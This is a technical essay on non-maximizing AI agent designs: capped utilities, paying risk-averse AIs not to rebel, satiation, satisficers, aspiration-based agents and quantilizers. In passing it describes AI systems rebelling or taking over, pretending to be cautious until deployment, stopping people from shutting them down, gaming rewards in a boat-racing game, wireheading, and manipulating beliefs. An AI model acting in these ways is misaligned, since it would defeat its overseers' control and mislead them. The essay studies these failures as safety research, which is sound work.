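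This is the closest operations research comes to a defense against errors in the metric itself, but it covers only errors in quantities the planner has listed. The least fragile plan for a target of 2,000 takes 85.7 labor hours, so it still causes about 230 of the damage the planner left out. The plan for a target of 1,600 avoids this damage only because it happens to need fewer hours.

### The pink car and the paperclip count

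An obvious way to keep an AI agent from doing too much is to give it a goal it can complete. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, so it seems the agent should paint one car and stop.

If the agent maximizes expected utility, it won't necessarily stop after one car. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so, as in the P-model, it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. The cap removes any reward for a second car once the first is certainly pink, but the agent is never quite certain, because the first car might be the wrong shade or the agent's camera might be faulty.

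Suppose each car independently has one chance in 1,000 of not counting. Painting one gives a success probability of 0.999, and painting two gives 0.999999. Each further car removes 99.9 percent of the remaining chance of failure, but the probability never reaches 1. If the agent can always use more energy or matter to raise the probability a little, the best plan uses everything it can reach.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about paperclips in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent told to make at least a million paperclips would never assign zero probability to having failed, so it would go on making them. Telling it to make exactly a million doesn't help, because it could keep counting them, checking its sensors and building more computers to reduce the chance of a mistake.

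A goal program does not have this problem when its figures are certain, because its penalty is zero everywhere beyond the target. When the figures are uncertain, the expected penalty keeps falling slightly as the agent moves further past the target. A capped agent still would not give up a nearly certain pink car for a small chance of a million of them, as an uncapped agent might. The cap limits how much the agent can gain from any outcome, but not how much effort the agent will spend on making a good outcome more likely.

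### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that effort doesn't reduce the agent's utility. Suppose each car it paints reduces its utility by 0.0001. The second car adds 0.000999 to the probability of success, so it is worth painting. The third adds about 0.000001, so the agent stops at two. If each car reduced utility by 0.01, the agent would stop at one.

However, the penalty has to include whatever people want the agent to spare. If it covers paint but not electricity, the agent can use unlimited electricity to check its work. A penalty on side effects in general is also a proxy, and the agent will search as thoroughly for ways to lower it as for ways to raise its chance of success.

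The other assumption, that more certainty is always available, may be false. A deadline limits how much the agent can do. If its doubts have a common cause, such as having misunderstood the word "pink", painting more cars in the same color won't help, although investigating the instruction might. Rounding can also end the process, since a computer that stores the success probability as an ordinary 64-bit number will round it to exactly 1 after the sixth car. But this isn't a reliable limit, because a program that stored the probability of failure instead would keep registering improvements.

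So the argument shows that a capped utility doesn't by itself give an agent a stopping point, but not that every agent with such a goal would take over a car factory. Whether an agent would do so depends on its options, their drawbacks and how closely its choices follow expected utility, which is generally too hard to calculate exactly.

A designer could also replace maximization with a chance constraint, which lets the agent carry out any plan that has at least a 95 percent chance of success. The agent may then paint one car and stop, but it may also carry out any extreme plan with a higher chance of success, including building another agent that maximizes.

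### A cap that makes rebellion a bad bet

A cap on utility does little to limit an agent's effort, but it can make the agent uninterested in large but unlikely payoffs. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose using this effect to make deals with AI systems whose goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has little to lose by rebelling, so they suggest paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some vetting.

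The payment would be enormous if the AI valued every extra dollar equally. With a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AI systems to value additional resources less and less. Their running example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. It rises steeply at first and never exceeds 1.

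Suppose rebellion has a 50 percent chance of bringing unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5. Suppose also that the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that its developers will pay it the x dollars they have promised. It prefers to cooperate if:

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

exp(−0.01x) < 1/51

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

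The target interpretation makes this odd preference easier to understand. Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti (2015), in *A Target-Oriented Approach*, point out that a utility function of this shape corresponds to an exponentially distributed target. In the example, the average target is $100, so the AI acts as if it needed some unknown sum, usually less than a few hundred dollars, and nothing beyond it. A payment of $394 would cover that need 98 percent of the time, so a 51 percent chance of $394 is slightly more likely to cover it than a 50 percent chance of the universe.

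In general, if p is the chance of successful rebellion and q is the chance of payment, the smallest sufficient offer is 100 × ln(q/(q − p)). The next table applies the formula to other cases.

| Chance of successful rebellion | Chance of payment | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 |
| 52% | 51% | None |

A small payment is enough to keep the AI from rebelling if it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, but no amount is enough if it thinks payment is less likely. The AI's trust in its developers therefore matters far more than how much they offer.

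The AI could be less cautious. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but the necessary offer rises to about $3.9 million, which developers might still be able to afford for a very capable system. Too much caution, however, can make the AI prefer a small theft to cooperation. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that can either cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. The AI cooperates if its coefficient is 0.01 but steals if it is above about 0.07.

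The theft has the same explanation as the pink cars. An agent with a capped utility cares a great deal about certainty, so it cooperates only if cooperation is the surest way to get what it wants. The payment scheme relies on that preference, which the pink-car designer hoped wouldn't matter.

### Where the payment scheme could fail

Thornley and MacAskill accept that the scheme won't restrain an AI that is almost sure it could take over. They expect less powerful systems to come first, and hope to pay those to reveal bad goals or do safety research. Such help could be cheap. The AI in the example would accept $1.99 to complete a task that lowered its chance of successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent, while an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand almost 2 percent of the universe.

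A more serious doubt is whether caution learned in training would hold at much higher stakes. Developers can train an AI on real gambles, such as a choice between $4 for sure and an even chance of $10, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes of up to $100,000. They report early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over "substantially (though imperfectly)" to astronomically high ones. They acknowledge that choices in hypothetical gambles are only indirect evidence of what a system would do with a real opportunity. An AI that already had ambitious goals could also pretend to be cautious until its developers deployed it.

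Another objection is that preferring a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe is so foolish that a clever AI would reason its way out of it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preference is unusual but consistent. An agent that maximizes the expected value of any utility function satisfies the standard axioms, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. And with this particular utility function, an agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set. This shows that logic wouldn't force the AI to abandon its caution, but not that training would produce stable caution.

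Caution could also make an AI disobedient. An AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it added a tiny risk of disaster. Paying the AI helps if it expects to receive and spend the money even in a disaster, since it could then do some good with it. If it put the chance of that at 90 percent, it would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. But some instructions might increase a very small risk a thousandfold, and Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining their utility function with the goal of maximizing welfare.

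### Satisfying cheap preferences

A related proposal from 2026, called satiation, would satisfy desires an AI already has instead of training it to want less. For example, an AI might develop an unintended desire for high scores from the program that grades its work. Developers could give it the top score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. Supporters compare such desires to hunger, which is harmless when people have enough to eat but can drive almost anyone to steal when they don't.

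Suppose the AI would give up a guaranteed top score only for an option with at most a 1 percent chance of scoring zero. It would then leave its developers in charge unless its chance of taking over was at least about 0.99 times the probability it gives to their keeping their promise. The hope is that an AI whose score is already secure will stop cheating on tests and give more weight to its better motives, especially in safety research that is hard for people to check.

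By its own account, the proposal can fail if the AI also has ambitions that take many resources to satisfy, is confident of taking over, or doesn't believe that its developers will keep their word. In the first case, satiation can be harmful. If 90 percent of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10 percent is a wish for power, satisfying the wish for high scores leaves the wish for power in control. The proposal lists this among its main drawbacks and compares it to a hostile population that has more time to organize a revolt once it no longer has to search for food. The proposal also says that the AI would still be afraid of losing its guaranteed score, and that developers already have to look for hidden ambitions for other reasons.

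An AI's preferences are also difficult to determine. When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was told about the proposal and offered a choice of rewards, it mostly denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. Such answers could mean that the model has no preferences of this kind, can't report them, or expects people to disapprove of them.

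Commenters on a draft disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would still work hard. Some couldn't see why it wouldn't, while others thought a lack of effort would almost certainly make the idea fail. Supporters suggest extra training to restore the effort, but recognize that the AI might adapt and no longer be satisfied with the same reward. Simon's moving aspiration level has the same weakness, because if training raises the level whenever the AI meets it too easily, the preference may not stay easy to satisfy for long.

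## Giving a satisficing rule to an AI agent that plans

The pink-car agent would not have to keep painting if its designer let it carry out any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. It would be an expected-utility satisficer, an agent that may carry out any policy whose expected utility reaches a threshold, here 0.95. The rule sets no maximum, so it permits mild policies but doesn't require them. The agent could paint one car, but it could also convert every factory within reach to making pink cars, which might succeed with probability 0.99999999.

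Simon's house seller follows a similar rule, accepting an offer of $25,000 as readily as one of $15,000. But buyers make those offers, and a high one does no harm. An agent that plans generates its own options, which can include policies that no person would have considered and policies that change the agent itself.

The threshold also applies to an average, so a tiny chance of a huge payoff can meet it. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It meets this target once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. One reader pointed out that a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips would also meet it, because that averages ten. The pink-car agent would reject such odds, because its utility never exceeds 1.

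### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximizer. If U is the agent's utility and E stands for an expected value, his premise is:

E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so the maximizer does at least as well, except, Armstrong notes, when other agents punish maximizers. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that reaches its threshold. It could instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self, which may be less work if it can edit its own program. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless there are very well-designed rules against such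 moves.

A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting herself. Sally, a satisficer who wants an average of nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses the offer. As a satisficer she can't refuse the 9, so she averages 8.5 and misses her target. A maximizer would refuse and average 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

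The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, "refuse the first prize" would average 9 and she would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong replied that she would then be behaving like a maximizer anyway. That is true, but it happens because her target of 9 is the highest average the game allows, so only the best strategy reaches it. A profit target set at the factory's maximum had the same effect. With a target of 8.5, Sally could accept the first prize and still not need to rewrite herself.

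Another reader suggested that an agent with two targets might avoid maximizing, because maximizing one quantity could ruin the other. The reply was that a designer can combine both targets into one number, the smaller of the two surpluses, and the argument then applies to that number. Keeping the smaller surplus above zero on average is stricter than meeting each target on average. If a coin toss decides which quantity beats its target by 3 and which misses by 1, each beats its target by 1 on average, but the smaller surplus is always −1. Any policy that meets the stricter rule also meets both targets on average, so building a maximizer of the smaller surplus can still be an acceptable step.

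### Consistent but not stable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls a decision rule reflectively consistent if an agent following it would be willing to build another agent with the same rule, and reflectively stable if the agent would also reject replacing the rule with a different one. The expected-utility satisficer is consistent but not stable, because another satisficer or a maximizer can reach the threshold, so it would be willing to build either.

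Armstrong's inequality therefore shows that becoming a maximizer is usually acceptable to a satisficer. But a satisficer gains nothing from utility beyond the threshold, so the inequality doesn't show that it is likely to become one. When readers raised this objection, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer meets the requirement. Many other acts also meet it, including painting one car.

The agent's behavior depends on how it chooses among acceptable policies. If it tries familiar policies first, it will probably paint the car and stop. If it prefers whatever takes the least work to plan, Armstrong's argument is strong, because "build a maximizer" may be a short plan. If it picks at random, its behavior depends on what share of the acceptable policies involve a maximizer, which nobody knows for any realistic agent.

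Even a small share of acceptable policies that turn a satisficer into a maximizer would matter for an agent that makes many decisions, because a maximizer has little reason to change back. If the share is 1 percent, an agent that draws an acceptable policy at random every day has a 97 percent chance of becoming a maximizer within a year.

It is hard to write rules that stop a satisficer from becoming or building a maximizer. A ban on self-modification leaves the agent free to build a separate maximizer, which may keep working after the satisficer has finished. A ban on building maximizers has to define them, which is hard because many ordinary programs also pick the highest-ranked option. One idea discussed under Armstrong's post was to forbid the agent from ever letting its expected utility fall below the threshold again. But an agent could obey that rule by disabling its sensors or switching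 itself off once it reached the threshold, since it would then learn nothing that could lower its estimate.

### Mild optimization and low impact

Satisficing is one attempt at mild optimization, the broader aim of building an agent that completes its task without going to extremes. Researchers want a rule whose mildness they can adjust, that an agent with limited computing power can follow, and that still applies after the agent modifies itself.

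An agent that limits its own effort won't necessarily optimize mildly, because it might find it easy to build another system that optimizes relentlessly. Any measure of how much the agent optimizes therefore has to include the optimization done by the systems it builds.

A designer can make a maximizing agent stop searching early by giving it a penalty for each plan it evaluates. Suppose the values of possible plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent loses 0.02 for each new plan it evaluates. Looking further is worthwhile only while the best plan so far is worth less than 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8, so an agent that maximizes value minus penalties will stop at the first plan worth at least 0.8, as a satisficer would. But if it can run the search on a computer that the penalty doesn't cover, it has no reason to stop there.

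Low impact is a different aim from mild optimization. A low-impact agent tries to paint the car while changing as little else as possible. If it pursues that aim by maximizing, it will exploit any flaw in the measure of impact. A mild optimizer is less likely to exploit such a flaw, but mildness alone doesn't rule out an easy plan with enormous effects. A designer would want both low impact and mild optimization, along with a task that the agent can finish.

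### Satisficers and keeping options open

A satisficer might also be dangerous without building anything. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown give an agent more ways to reach almost any goal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that decision rules other than maximization can also tend to favor such steps.

Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example comes from Pac-Man. The player can go one way and be killed at once by a ghost, or go the other way and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these three outcomes in each of the six possible orders. They define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random, with equal probability, among the options that reach its threshold, which here is 3. The table shows each agent's chance of staying alive.

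| Value assigned to dying | Maximizer | Satisficer | Random choice of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (two orders) | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 (two orders) | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 (two orders) | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The satisficer favors survival in two of the six orders and is evenly split in the other four. A caption in the paper gives the share favoring survival as two-thirds for both satisficers and maximizers, but the figures beneath it show one-third for satisficers.

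The general theorem compares a larger set of options with a smaller one. The larger set must contain n copies of the smaller, meaning that swapping outcomes turns the smaller set into n different parts of the larger. The swaps must also leave the full list of options unchanged. Suppose the values of any utility function are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way. Leaving out ties, at least n times as many shufflings make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for satisficers, maximizers, agents that minimize utility, and any other agent whose decision rule depends only on the options' expected utilities.

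The averages in the table show why the result covers so many rules. Two of the three outcomes involve staying alive, and shuffling the values treats every outcome alike, so each agent survives two-thirds of the time however hard it optimizes. If survival led to 500 outcomes instead of two, the average would be 99.8 percent. Making an agent satisfice doesn't change the number of outcomes. But a high average is not evidence that a satisficer has a drive toward power, since an agent that ignores its utility has the same average.

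The theorem doesn't cover satisficers whose choice depends on something besides expected utility, such as Simon's seller, who accepts offers in the order they arrive, or an agent that tries familiar policies first. It also matters whether the agent chooses randomly among first moves or among outcomes. If the threshold is so low that everything passes, an agent that picks its first move at random survives half the time, while one that picks an outcome at random survives two-thirds of the time. Turner's forum post, also called *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, accordingly lists "satisficers (as I formalized them)" among the designs the results cover.

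How far the theorem applies to real systems is open to dispute. It gives every shuffling equal weight, whereas designers choose goals for a purpose and training shapes them further. Turner and Tadepalli state that they have not proved that people will build agents that seek power over the world, but they speculate that better training methods make agents easier to redirect from one outcome to another, and so more subject to the tendency. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is more skeptical, argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems fail to support the claim about power-seeking on which arguments for existential risk rely.

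### Aiming at a value

Another way to address the missing upper limit is to have the agent aim at a particular value instead of accepting anything above it. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents this way and calls their target values aspirations. One of its examples is a system told to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

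Suppose an agent has an aspiration of 10 and two actions, one with an expected value of 12 and the other with 4. It takes the better action with probability

(10 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.75,

which gives an average of 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. An expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 10 could take the better action with any probability from 0.75 to 1. The aspiration removes that freedom, and with it the option of maximizing.

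Most tasks take several steps, so the agent needs a way to carry its aspiration from one step to the next. The method in *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* starts by computing the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could achieve from each situation and after each action. After acting, the agent notes where its aspiration for the action fell within that action's range, and aims for the same relative position in the new situation's range.

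The post illustrates this with a shopper who wants an average of 2.5 apples and can buy one or two packs of three at the market. Taking the bus gives a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time, so the expected total lies between 2 and 4. The aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way along that range. If the bus arrives in time, the possible totals run from 3 to 6, and the same relative position is 3.75. The shopper therefore buys two packs with probability 0.25 and one pack otherwise. Including the trips that arrive too late to buy any apples, the average is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

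The post proves that the method hits the target on average whenever the agent's model of the world is correct and the target lies within the feasible range, but individual outcomes can still miss it. For example, someone who can buy one apple a day and wants one after two days would toss a coin each day, and half the time would end up with none or two. The post also warns that an agent could achieve a pre-industrial average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The choice of actions to mix therefore matters as well as the target.

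### Several criteria at once

Goals like the climate example involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that lets the user specify a region of acceptable average totals. For example, the user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, costing at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, so the user doesn't need to choose the weights that a goal program often requires.

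The attainable averages form a many-sided region, like the factory's feasible plans. Because its shape can be complicated, the agent works with a simpler region inside it. With d metrics, this simpler region has d + 1 corners, so with two metrics it is a triangle. Each corner is the result of a policy the agent knows how to follow.

At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one more in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it shifts the acceptable region, and shrinks it if necessary, until the region fits within what that candidate can achieve. A linear program then assigns probabilities to the candidates, making the freely chosen action as likely as possible while keeping the mixture inside the original region. After acting, the agent adjusts the region again for the state it has reached. Dima and colleagues prove that this works if the agent has a correct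 model of its environment, the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and the initial target overlaps the simpler region.

The agent can use its free choice to apply safety criteria. It could prefer actions that resemble those of people doing similar tasks, or avoid situations where it could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures outright, because each is another proxy. They would use the measures to make some actions more likely than others, while keeping the choice partly random.

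Averages can still hide harm when there are several criteria. Suppose the factory's aspiration is an average profit of 2,000 and an average of at most 80 labor hours. It could make 20 units of each product in half of its production periods, earning 1,400 in 60 hours, and follow the profit maximizer's plan in the other half, earning 2,600 in 100 hours. This meets both targets, but each 100-hour period does 800 of damage, so the average true worth is 1,600. Making 20 units of A and 40 of B in every period would meet the same aspiration and be worth 2,000. The designer could add a criterion that discourages variation, but would first need a reason to suspect that variation was harmful.

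### What the tests found

Dima and colleagues mainly tested how much computation their method needs. They generated random environments with ten steps and between one and eight metrics, and ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics. With d metrics, the agent found suitable corner policies after trying fewer than 2d + 1 of them on average, which suggests that the computation grows manageably as metrics are added. In a demonstration on a five-by-five grid with two metrics, the agent's final target was still inside the region it had started with. Neither the simulations nor the demonstration measured whether the agent behaved more safely than a maximizer.

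Agents that have to estimate the values of their actions by trial and error had more trouble. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports a two-month internship project, supervised by Heitzig, on such agents. The simplest version always aimed for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest estimated value of its available actions. This worked predictably when actions affected only the immediate reward. In one two-step problem, however, the average return was 20λ², so aiming for the midpoint (λ = 0.5) produced 5, a quarter of the maximum.

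The project then tried to train agents to reach a stated total. The results were promising in simple problems with repeated choices among a few uncertain rewards, but agents fell short of their targets in more complex settings. A maximizer can do well with poor estimates as long as it ranks the best action first, whereas an agent that aims at a value needs accurate estimates. Early in training the estimates were too low, which made the targets seem out of reach, so the agents chose the maximizing actions.

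A cruder method was more stable in the experiments. The agent subtracts each reward it receives from its remaining target. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will hit its original target on average, because it may overshoot and have no way to lower its total. In the project's example, an agent aiming for 10 receives 15 on its first step half the time and otherwise finishes with exactly 10, so it averages 12.5.

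*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a different learning rule, which values each action by its share of past trials multiplied by how far its results exceed or miss an aspiration level. This rule has a related difficulty with high targets, because the agent's exploration never settles if the aspiration level is too high. Bounded targets may also lead an agent to tamper with whatever measures its success. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) discusses this problem, known as wireheading, for rewards modeled on bodily needs.

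### Performance, and conflict with people

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects satisficers and quantilizers because it predicts they would lose too much performance for the safety they add. They restrict an agent's planning everywhere instead of only where it is dangerous. The paper doesn't measure this loss, which should vary with the task. An agent that has to paint one car loses nothing by stopping once it has done so, but an agent that has to find the best drug for a disease could lose a great deal by settling for an adequate one.

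A modest goal can also conflict with what people want. An agent asked for only a few trillion paperclips might expect people to shut it down before it finished, and conclude that the surest way to reach its target was to stop them. Asking for exactly that number, rather than at least that many, wouldn't help, since a shutdown would still leave the agent short.

SatisfIA's members accept the point and think non-maximization may contribute to safety but is not a complete solution. They see such conflicts as ultimately between people, because a person gave the agent its task. They think a system should refuse tasks that interfere with other people's goals, and that a panel of people might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. They would also use the agent's freedom in choosing actions to limit how much power it acquires. This last proposal also addresses Turner and Tadepalli's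 theorem, since an agent that takes its own power into account no longer chooses by expected utility alone. The other proposals depend on someone noticing the conflict in advance, which is easy if the agent would make trillions of paperclips but much harder if no metric records the damage.

A related proposal builds people's power into the agent's goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) has an agent "softly" maximize a measure of people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. It analyzes simple situations, reports an experiment in a small grid world, and suggests that such agents might be safer than reward maximizers. But it also lists unwelcome incentives, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused or destroyed. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), still lists both.

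## Quantilization: sampling from the better part of trusted behavior

An agent that aims at a target may reach it by a plan no person would have considered, because a target restricts only the result. A quantilizer restricts the means by sampling from actions a trusted source might take, favoring those that score well. An action the source would almost never take therefore stays unlikely, however high it scores.

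### The procedure

Jessica Taylor's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a base distribution, which gives each action a the probability γ(a) that the trusted source would take it.
2. Rank the actions by the expected value of the metric.
3. Go down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to q, and discard everything below that point.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

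Suppose the factory's managers have chosen among five plans in the past, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses how often they chose each plan as its base distribution. Each labor hour above 80 again causes hidden damage of 40.

| Plan | Base chance | Profit | Hidden damage | Chance at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 20, B = 60 | 1% | 2,600 | 800 | 10% |
| A = 0, B = 80 | 4% | 2,400 | 0 | 40% |
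| A = 10, B = 60 | 15% | 2,200 | 0 | 50% |
| A = 20, B = 40 | 30% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 20, B = 30 | 50% | 1,700 | 0 | 0 |

The two most profitable plans account for 5 percent of the managers' choices. Including all of the next plan's share would bring the total to 20 percent, so the quantilizer counts only a third of that share to reach 10 percent. The quantilizer's choices have an average true worth of 2,240, compared with 1,894 for copying the managers and 1,800 for maximizing profit.

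With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates its base. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the base might take.

### Why hidden harm grows by at most 1/q

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. If the action is above the cutoff, Q(a) = γ(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. If it is below the cutoff, Q(a) = 0. If the cutoff falls within the action's share, the quantilizer counts only part of γ(a), and Q(a) is less than γ(a)/q. So for every action:

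Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the metric omits, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. In the factory example, the harm reaches this limit exactly, since the managers' plans do 8 units of damage on average and the quantilizer's do 80. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't suspect that the harm exists.

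If the trusted source would take some disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer takes it at most once in 1,000 when q = 0.1 and at most once in 100 when q = 0.01. At q = 0.0001 the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the risk. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making people die of something else. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that strategy if the trusted source would very rarely choose it. The same bound applies to building a maximizer. An expected-utility satisficer may do this freely, but a quantilizer does it at most 1/q times as often as the trusted source.

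### The best rule against an adversary

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this protection does better on the metric. Suppose a rule takes some action a with probability greater than γ(a)/q. An adversary can then set the hidden cost to 1/γ(a) for that action and to zero for all others. The base's expected cost is 1, but the rule's is more than 1/q. So any rule that keeps the bound for every possible cost must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under those caps because it gives the top-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next, until no probability is left.

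The adversary in this proof knows the rule and can put the harm anywhere, as long as the average harm under the base distribution stays the same. Searching for high scores on a real metric can have a similar effect, even though no adversary arranges the metric's errors. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) note in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that randomizing would achieve nothing if the faulty rewards were scattered at random. In their examples, the faults are in the states the agent seeks out. In one, a boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.

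A designer who knows more than the theorem assumes can sometimes do better. Suppose the factory's quantilizer skipped the top 1 percent of the managers' choices and drew from the next 10 percent. It would avoid all the damage and raise the average true worth from 2,240 to 2,280. If the damage came from some other plan, though, skipping the top would only reduce profit. Skipping the highest scores makes sense if there is reason to think the metric's errors grow with the score.

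### A limit on departure, with no level to reach

MIRI calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing. The two have a similar purpose, but a quantilizer has no threshold for a good enough score. If every plan in the table earned 1,000 more, the quantilizer would choose each plan with the same probability as before, but all five would now meet a planner's profit target of 2,000. If every plan in the base were poor, the quantilizer would return a poor plan, while a satisficer would keep searching and a goal program would get as close to the target as the factory's limits allowed.

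A target limits how much a plan can gain on the metric, whereas q limits how far behavior can move from the base, which matters when the metric has a loophole. The goal program in the factory created a reason to move work to a night crew whose hours nobody recorded. A quantilizer with the same goals as its metric would also rank such plans highly, but at q = 0.1 it would choose them at most ten times as often as the managers do. This limit protects well if the managers have hidden hours once in a thousand decisions, but it gives no protection if they have done so once in every five.

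### Repeated decisions

The 1/q bound applies to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A disastrous sequence that the base distribution would produce once in a billion runs could then happen every time without violating the bound.

Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds, and higher numbers score better. The base distribution is uniform. Hidden harm occurs only if both numbers are at least 0.875, which happens in 1 of 64 cases under the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes each round separately at q = 0.125 always picks numbers in that range, so it always causes harm, 64 times as often as the base distribution. An agent that treats the pair as one choice and samples from the top eighth of all pairs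 causes harm one time in eight.

If the harm from each round is independent of the other rounds and adds up, quantilizing every round separately is fine, because the total is still at most 1/q times the base's total. But harm can also depend on the combination of actions. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base that does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the record as software. A policy that spelled out a dangerous program would make each trade only twice as likely as the base does, but the whole sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Quantilizing each trade on its own merits wouldn't produce that sequence, but a designer couldn't rule it out by checking only the individual trades.

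*SPoRt* (2025) derives the compounding bound for agents trained by trial and error. If every action in every situation is at most α times as likely as under the base policy, the chance of violating a safety requirement over T steps is at most α^T times the chance under the base policy. The bound requires no knowledge of how the environment works, but *SPoRt* recommends it only for short episodes. Keeping the total factor to 10 over ten steps requires an α of at most 1.26, which corresponds to a quantilizer that discards only the worst 21 percent of actions at each step.

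Treating the whole run as one choice keeps the factor at 1/q but lowers performance, because few sequences of ten ordinary choices are exceptional throughout. If the factory drew from the top 10 percent of ten-year sequences of the managers' plans, it would earn roughly 2,030 a year, compared with 2,320 if it quantilized each year separately.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, takes a middle way, limiting how often the agent visits each situation over the whole run. The approach assumes finitely many situations and actions, and attaches both the reward and the hidden penalty to situations. Suppose the reference policy's average penalty is at most η. If no situation takes up more than r times as large a share of the agent's time as it does under the reference policy, the agent's average penalty is at most rη. The agent therefore picks the policy with the highest value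 of

average reward − η × r,

where r is the largest of these ratios. It never enters a situation that the reference policy never enters, since the ratio would be infinite. Kosoy showed that a linear program finds the exact answer, with the share of time spent on each action in each situation as the unknowns. So this kind of quantilizer is not much harder to compute than an ordinary optimal policy. But it needs an accurate model of the environment, and its guarantee depends on the penalties adding up. To cover the trading program, each situation would have to include the full record of earlier trades, which makes the number of situations astronomical.

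### Choosing at random among rewarding states

Everitt and colleagues study a version without a trusted source. Their agent explores until it has visited every state of its environment, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1. They assume that a fraction f of the states may report false rewards, and that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify. The chance of picking a false one is then at most f/(1 − δ), and the average true reward is at least:

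δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees (1 − √f)². If one state in 1,000 is false, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the reward per step, whereas a maximizing agent can lose nearly all of it under the same assumptions.

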